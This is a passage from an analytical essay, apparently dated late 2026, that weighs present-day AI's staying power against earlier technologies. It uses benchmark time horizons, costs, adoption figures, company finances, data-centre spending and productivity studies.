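| Remote Labor Index | As good as a professional's work | 41.3% | Working with a client, and the cost of checking |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A maintainer would accept the change | 49.1% | Deciding what to build |
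| METR time horizon | Half of tasks of that length completed | Up to 27 hours | Most work without a checkable answer |

These figures are much better evidence than those for the transputer or the Fifth Generation's machines, which came from tiny programs that nobody needed to run. But they still come from tests in which somebody chose the projects, wrote clear instructions and supplied the necessary files. That preparation is often a large part of the job.

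### What a 27-hour horizon means

As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers first record how long human experts take to complete each task. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time, and read off the length at which the chance is 50%. The usual curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1. Then the same model has much shorter horizons at higher standards of reliability.

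| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.75 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

A company that can tolerate a model failing half the time would describe it very differently from a company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred attempts.

The bottom rows also depend heavily on the shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that shape, and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in time horizons took place within this easier range, so recent growth, which took place outside it, is more impressive.

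The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task, and it had to estimate times for tasks where nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time as well.

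### The same models at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post, provides the most useful check by examining how coding agents perform on tasks that the company's employees actually gave them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model).

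The task length at which AI succeeds half the time on OpenAI's own work is therefore probably around two to four hours, well below 27. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the figures at 80% reliability and finds a bigger gap. For the best models of September 2026, Naam extrapolates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its real work and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

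Naam's ratios are probably too high. They fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when Naam compares the same models on both sides. The benchmark figures are also extrapolated from other scores, and METR's own tests showed at most 27 hours at 50% reliability, which implies much less at 80%. Naam also discusses the objection that employees sometimes ask for things that cannot be done. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent that completes nine out of ten of the others succeeds on only 76.5% of all requests, which is below the 80% level.

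Even so, the gap is too large to ignore. In the two OpenAI figures, success falls only from 80% to 46% as tasks become roughly 15 times as long, so length is a weak guide to which tasks will fail. A manager cannot avoid most failures by giving agents only short jobs, because many of those fail too.

### Is anything else improving faster?

For most users, the alternative to an AI model is a person or an ordinary program. AI is gaining on skilled people wherever anyone can measure it, because the length of task it can manage doubles every few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of ability began to rise faster around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

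Ordinary programs remain cheaper and more reliable than language models for any task that someone can specify exactly, such as adding up a payroll. But an AI agent can write and run such programs itself, so it benefits from conventional software much as early web browsers benefited from Gopher's menus.

Symbolic reasoning, the approach behind expert systems and the Fifth Generation, used to be the main alternative to trained models within AI. It has not overtaken them, but it has become useful alongside them. Anthropic reports that its new models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A program based on strict logical rules checks what the trained model writes.

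No fundamentally different approach to general machine intelligence is improving at a rate comparable to that of large trained models. But nearly all the money and specialized hardware now go to those models, so a better idea could lack both, as neural networks did in the 1990s. It could also be easy to overlook, as neural networks were in 2005, when a few researchers were running them on gaming graphics cards.

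### What another task costs

Developers had to write and maintain separate rules for every subject an expert system covered. A single large language model can summarize a lease, correct a program and translate a recipe when asked in plain language, without anyone building a new knowledge base for each task.

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The previous version cost $10 and $50. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, reading a 30,000-word contract takes about 40,000 tokens and costs 32 cents. A 750-word summary adds 4 cents. If the model also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, that adds 40 cents.

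The price of output from the best models has fallen by only a third since March 2023, though the models are far more capable. OpenAI then charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, while Fable's output price is $40. The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens it uses, and agents use many because they read files, try things, fail and start again. Cheaper tokens have made it worthwhile to use far more of them. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, which would buy 575 million tokens at Fable's output price.

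Training costs have gone the other way. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. If that continued, a run that cost $100 million would after three years cost

$$100 \times 2.4^3 \approx 1{,}380$$

million dollars. The estimate is two years old, and companies now publish too little to update it with confidence.

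A developer pays this cost once per model, however many people use it. A cost of $1.38 billion comes to about $14 per million tokens when spread over 100 trillion tokens, and $1.38 per million when spread over a quadrillion. This cost, per token, therefore falls as use grows, as the development cost per copy of a program does. But rivals release new models every few months, which leaves the developer less time to recover the cost of its own.

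### Errors and the work of checking

The token price also leaves out the person who has to check the result. Suppose a job takes a person *H* hours, an agent gets it right with probability *p*, and checking takes *c* hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the average time is

$$c + (1-p)H$$

Using an agent saves time on average only if checking its work takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the hours the project would take a person. An agent that succeeds at 41.3% of ten-hour projects saves time if checking takes under about four hours. At 2.5%, the best result in October 2025, checking had to take less than 15 minutes, which made agents nearly useless for such projects. The improvement since then matters more than a rise of 39 percentage points might suggest, because agents now save time on a lot of work where they previously didn't.

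This rough calculation assumes that the checker catches every mistake and that a failed attempt is worthless, though people often repair one. It also leaves out the consequences of missed errors. But it explains why programmers took to AI so readily. They can run a program and see at once whether it works, while someone checking a market analysis may have to repeat most of the research.

The neural networks that read cheques in the 1990s set doubtful cheques aside, so bank staff knew which ones to review. An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks would be much more valuable if it could reliably identify the 54% it fails, but the benchmarks above do not measure this ability.

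Expert systems cost more to maintain with each rule their owners added, and present-day AI still has a similar problem because users pay to have each answer checked. If a business needs a person to review every result, the hundredth costs as much to review as the first.

### Who else can build one

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each built models near the top of the field. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access to Google's latest model in October, four weeks before Fable 5.2 came out. The technique has not depended on a single company's success, as the transputer and Itanium each did.

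Chinese developers are some months behind, but many of their best models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as American companies that use them. According to the chairs' report, companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Because the chairs had reason to play down the models' quality, their account of why companies like them is more convincing than a seller's would be.

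These versions are only partly independent. They share a basic design, the transformer, and most developers depend on Nvidia's chips, although Google has its own. Some developers also train models on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of this in 2025. A distilled model is weaker evidence that others can reproduce the original work, but it still shows that it is hard for one company to keep the abilities to itself.

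If every AI company closed, people who had downloaded a model with open weights could keep running it, though they would have nobody to train the next one. By contrast, when Inmos's owner discontinued the transputer, customers could not make their own chips.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Most attempts to measure progress towards AI that can do its own research use tasks with verifiable answers, so they may greatly overstate that progress. In the three researchers' first open-ended tests, agents tried to do AI research from start to finish, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

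There is good reason to expect such a gap, because reinforcement learning relies on measuring which attempts succeeded. A computer can grade a million attempts at a programming problem overnight, but nobody can grade choices of research direction that quickly, and some take years to judge.

METR's November results support part of the argument. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's trouble with its employees' tasks supports the same part of the argument.

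It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can evidently clear that bar without being useful to METR's researchers, but this is still an improvement. The Remote Labor Index also weakens the argument that the gap is growing. Its projects have no single right answer and are judged by people, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Showing that the gap is growing would require measuring progress on both sides, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

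People who expect faster change do not answer this argument directly. They mostly point to the laboratories, where they think AI research is already speeding up. If so, agents' weakness at open-ended work may matter less, because researchers can choose the direction themselves and leave agents the parts that a computer can check.

None of this is a prediction that AI will fade. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet, and the 2026 article forecasts that its abilities will keep improving quickly. The dispute is about how much work AI will be able to do and how soon.

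### AI that helps to build AI

Engineers have long used computers to design computers, and compiler writers use old compilers to make new ones. But the transputer did little to help design its successor, the T9000. AI models now write code and run experiments for the people who build the next models. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI improves AI with little human help, recursive self-improvement.

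The companies differ on how far this has gone. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's estimate that agents do three days' work for every day's work by its researchers. OpenAI added that people still set the priorities and that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as such figures.

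A standard formula shows why. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If programming takes up 60% of research time and becomes ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if programming were instant, research would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% of the time would remain. That time might be spent waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run.

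The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to Anthropic's internal information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, as computer makers once relied on Intel's.

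Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research, although AI had automated some parts (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google credited the model's better-than-expected score to more computing power and organizational investment.

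Then, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The situation may have changed in the six weeks after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely, to include programmers using AI, for example. The October report is better evidence, because Google had to define what it was measuring.

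How much AI's speedup of AI research matters depends on whether the gains compound. If a new generation of models used to take 12 months and AI doubles the speed of research once, each generation takes 6 months. If every generation doubles the speed again, they take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and any number of generations takes less than 12 months in total. Roughly for this reason, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Some limit would keep the intervals from shrinking to zero, most obviously the supply of chips or the time it takes to train a model. Nobody has shown which limit comes first or how far away it is.

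Even a one-off doubling improves the technique's chances of lasting, because it makes a long stall like the T9000's less likely. It does less for any one company, because competitors have the same help.

### Four of the seven questions in December 2026

| Question | Signal | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its performance figures come from ordinary work? | Mixed | The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, and OpenAI has measured agents on its employees' tasks | The best-known figures come from tidier tasks, and results on everyday work are much lower |
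| Is it gaining on its rivals? | Present | Time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and no different approach is close | Progress on open-ended work is hard to measure |
| Does each further use cost less than the last? | Mixed | One model serves many tasks, and a new one takes only a request | People have to check many of the answers, and training costs have risen |
| Have independent groups built working versions? | Present | Several American and Chinese developers have, and anyone can run the open-weight models | Most share a design and a chip supplier, and some learn from one another's models |

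The third sign is the hardest to judge. It is already present in programming and mathematics, where a computer can do much of the checking. In legal advice or market research, it depends on whether reviewers can safely check fewer answers as the models improve. A company can find that out only by counting the mistakes it catches.

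## Present-day AI: who uses it and who pays

More than a billion people use AI, far more than used any of the seven earlier technologies at its judgement date, but many use it lightly and pay nothing. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and about 50 million paying subscribers, or roughly one user in eighteen. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts as one weekly user, as does a programmer who works with it all day.

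### How many businesses use it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. A working paper based on this survey, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, reports that 18% used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. If each business counts in proportion to its number of employees, the figure is 32%. Businesses that use AI must therefore be larger, with about

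$$\frac{32/18}{68/82} \approx 2.1$$

times as many employees on average as those that don't.

Workers report more use than their employers do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI (which produces text, pictures or computer code) for work in November 2025. Some employees probably use chatbots without telling their managers, and a manager who knows that one person drafts letters with ChatGPT may not think of the business as using AI.

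Adoption is growing steadily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts business adoption at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, describing a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the Census Bureau's survey covered only AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when the bureau broadened the question to any business function.

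Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, which was close to the actual figure.

Hours of use are a better guide to how much people rely on AI than these percentages, none of which measures it. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) estimated that American workers used generative AI for 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

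Large, repeated payments are also good evidence of reliance. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million or more a year, and 250 of them pay at least $10 million. Companies do not spend that much on a trial. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but their payments came to less than 0.1% of their expenses in the third quarter. That small share could mean that they have plenty of room to spend more, or that most of them could still manage without Anthropic's products.

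### What companies can keep

A company can start using a language model without replacing any of its software. Employees type requests in ordinary language, and the model reads the documents, spreadsheets and program code they already have. A bank can ask a model to explain its forty-year-old programs and keep running them. By contrast, Itanium's customers had to recompile their programs, and buyers of expert systems had to turn their specialists' knowledge into rules.

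Getting much benefit from AI is harder, because the company may have to change how it works. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim that needs only two hours of work. The rest of the time, the file waits for somebody to pick it up. If AI cuts the work to 20 minutes, the customer still waits nearly ten days, unless the insurer also changes who has to approve a claim and in what order.

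Companies that use agents have to make further changes. An agent that can search all of a company's files might tell an employee what a colleague earns, so the company has to decide which information each person may see. It must also decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and write down customs that experienced staff already know, such as which clients always get a discount.

Customers can leave AI services as easily as they adopt them, which is a drawback for sellers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut or stop their use with little or no notice. Customers also move quickly from one model to the next. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

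### Do prices cover costs?

Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money mainly by selling access to models, so their results are the best evidence on whether users pay enough. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes them. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports. *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* (The Information) gives its revenue, and *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破* (TechnoEdge, 2026) gives its operating loss, the loss from running the business before interest and tax.

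| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | About $10.9 billion |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | About $2.09 |

Anthropic was close to breaking even. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, and its third-quarter costs included a non-cash expense of $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to computing capacity that Anthropic bought at short notice and at high prices. OpenAI spent about twice what it earned, and investors had to cover the difference.

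OpenAI's growth has also stalled since then. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue times 12, so OpenAI was taking in about $4.2 billion a month.

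Whether prices cover costs depends on which costs are included. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion. By Kahn's account, it spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. Customers therefore paid almost seven times what it cost to run the models for them. Subtracting both expenses from revenue left $4.2 billion for salaries and everything else.

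Training new models is a regular cost of staying in business for Anthropic, unless every competitor stops training at the same time. Stopping alone would make the company extremely profitable on paper, but most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, so customers would soon leave for a competitor's newer one. Competition is also pushing prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

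### When suppliers are also investors

Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing. But the marketplaces are mostly a sales channel. For example, a hospital that already has an Amazon account can order Anthropic's models through it, and the hospital is still the customer.

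The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even if all five were suppliers or investors, roughly three-quarters of revenue would have come from other customers, though some of those may have had such ties too. This is a much healthier position than that of the Fifth Generation project, which had no outside customers.

Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in nine months, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation.

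Suppliers' sales are a worse guide to demand for AI than Anthropic's or OpenAI's own revenue, because suppliers invest in the AI companies that buy from them. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic's share sale. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the same maker's chips, the maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no user of AI has paid for anything. The AI company cannot count the investment as revenue.

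### The bill for data centres

The largest sums go into building data centres and filling them with chips. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to about $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five technology companies at as much as $828 billion.

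Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in future years, according to a Bloomberg tally reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases. Alphabet alone has promised over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Some payments run for 30 years. The total includes things unrelated to AI data centres, such as rights to films and music, but excludes the companies' existing leases and debts.

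Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, now spend more cash on running costs and new equipment than their businesses bring in (negative free cash flow), so they must borrow or use their savings.

Many of the promises do not yet appear on the companies' balance sheets. *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (凤凰网, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis of one example, the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta agreed to rent it for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20. If Meta leaves early, it must cover the losses of investors who lent money for the building. Meta considers that unlikely, so it records no debt for the guarantee, and accounting rules keep the lease itself off the balance sheet until the rent begins.

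A rough calculation shows how much income this building would need. Suppose 60% of the $740 billion buys chips that last five years and the rest buys buildings that last twenty. The cost per year of use, in billions of dollars, is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 740}{5} + \frac{0.4 \times 740}{20} \approx 104$$

At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $108 billion a year. That would just about cover the annual depreciation on one year's construction, leaving nothing for electricity or staff. If the four companies spent as much on construction every year for five years, annual depreciation would reach about $520 billion.

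The comparison is too harsh, because the four companies have other uses for their data centres. Meta and Google use AI to choose advertisements, and thousands of other businesses rent computing from Amazon and Microsoft. Even so, AI revenue has to keep growing very fast for several years to justify the spending.

### What the productivity studies found

Customers will keep paying more only if AI helps them get more done. Researchers have used several methods to test whether it does, with very different results.

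The best-known positive result comes from a software company's customer-support department. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support workers as the company gave them an AI assistant at different times, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Beginners gained the most, while the most skilled workers became only slightly faster and their answers got slightly worse.

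*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, also reports gains for programmers. The trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, some of whom were randomly given a coding assistant. Those with access completed 26% more tasks than those without. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%, and the number of completed tasks doesn't measure code quality.

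METR found the opposite in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

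METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become so attached to AI that they refused to join a study that might forbid it, or withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without it. Their refusal is evidence that they rely on AI, though the first study showed that people can be attached to a tool that slows them down.

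Gains on single tasks have been slow to appear in firms' overall results. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time. The records showed no effect on pay or hours worked, and were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 1%. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

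These studies all tested tools much weaker than those of late 2026. The support workers' assistant predated ChatGPT, and the best model at the time of METR's first experiment could manage only tasks of an hour or two. The studies are good evidence of what AI had done by then, but weak evidence of its current abilities.

### Late or small?

Economists who expect large gains from AI point out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) gives the standard example. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the benefit came in the 1920s. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. An insurer that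 uses AI to assess claims faster but keeps its ten-day process is in the same position as those early adopters.

Reorganizing can also make productivity look worse for a while. A firm that assigns 50 people to redesign its work pays their salaries right away, but their better methods do not raise its output until later.

The case for small gains starts from arithmetic. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates the effect on the whole economy as

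$$\text{gain} = \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average saving on them}$$

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile to use in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Based on early experiments, he put the average cost saving on those tasks at 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of only 0.66% over ten years. If firms used AI for the full 20% of tasks with the same average saving, the gain would be 2.9%.

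Most of the disagreement is about how these numbers will change. Acemoglu based them on models that helped people write and answer questions. Agents that complete whole projects would raise both numbers, but people still have to check much of the agents' work. The formula also leaves out entirely new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than savings on existing work.

Supporters can use the argument from electricity to explain away any disappointing result. A fair version makes a prediction that could prove false, namely that firms that reorganized early should now be pulling ahead of similar firms that did not. Nobody has yet shown this across an economy. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is more than Acemoglu's estimate for ten years but far less than those spending on data centres seem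 to assume.

### Another dot-com boom?

Some of the telecommunications companies that laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s bought their equipment with loans from its makers, such as Lucent. Chip makers' investments in AI companies resemble those loans. Valuations are similar too. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) values Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the past year, roughly the multiple at which investors valued Cisco, the leading maker of network equipment, in March 2000.

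One important difference from the dot-com boom is that AI shows no sign yet of unused capacity. After the dot-com crash, most of the new fibre carried nothing, whereas in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic paid extra for computing because it could not get enough. The companies paying are also different. Many dot-com companies had hardly any sales, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses. Those profits protect them better than they protect their suppliers, or companies such as Oracle that depend more on borrowing.

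The equipment left over from an AI crash would be less useful than surplus fibre was. Fibre lasts for decades, and later internet companies used the surplus at low cost. If GPU speeds keep doubling every 1.43 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, new chips will be about 11 times as fast after five years, and few people will want the old ones. The buildings and their power connections would keep more of their value.

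On 20 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.28%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed more than 10% below its recent high, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Reuters attributes the decline to doubts about whether AI spending will pay off soon enough, political obstacles to data centres and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. None of these means that the models work less well. News that OpenAI's revenue had stalled contributed to another fall on 4 December. That news matters more because it concerns what customers are willing to buy.

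### What a crash would and would not change

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so it can collapse while use of the product grows, as Amazon's did in the dot-com crash. Cisco's shares also lost more than 80% after March 2000 and did not pass their peak until December 2025, by which time its annual sales had tripled.

If the AI industry crashed financially, the existing models would still work. Running its models costs Anthropic only about 15% of what customers pay, so someone would find it profitable to keep them available. Computing would probably become cheaper as bankrupt owners sold their data centres.

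Progress in AI is more vulnerable to a loss of funding than progress on the web was, because anyone could improve a website for the price of a server. At its recent rate of loss, OpenAI needs about $11 billion from investors every quarter. Anthropic is in a stronger position because it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale raised another $93.5 billion. But it has committed to spending $895.4 billion, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That $70 billion is about equal to a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic owes much of the committed money even if customers stop buying.

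Suppose a crash stopped training budgets from growing. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year, and the speed of GPUs grows about 1.6 times a year. If chip prices stay the same, the computing used in the largest runs grows by

$$2.4 \times 1.62 \approx 3.9$$

times a year, and takes about 1.7 years to increase tenfold. With a flat budget, only the chips would improve, and the same increase would take 4.8 years. Better training methods would make up some of the difference, and cheap second-hand computing might help for a year or two. Budgets that shrank would make the delay longer.

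A slowdown of that kind would be hard to distinguish from one caused by a technique reaching its limits. Inmos's customers in 1990 could see that the next transputer was late, but not why. To tell the two apart, an observer could check whether models still improved when someone paid for more training, and whether people kept using existing models.

### The other three questions in December 2026

| Question | Signal | Evidence for | Evidence against |
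|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders rely on it for real work? | Present | Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and about 41% of people surveyed used generative AI for work | Only about a fifth of American businesses use it, and most workers use it for a small part of the week |
| Can users adopt it and keep what they have? | Present | Models accept ordinary language and work with existing files and programs | Firms have to reorganize to get much of the benefit |
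| Do users pay for it, or sponsors? | Mixed | Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its operating costs, including training | Investors cover about half of OpenAI's costs, and the data centres depend on revenue that does not exist yet |

Who pays for AI could change within a few quarters. Customer payments covered all of Anthropic's costs, including training new models, in the second quarter of 2026 but not in the third.
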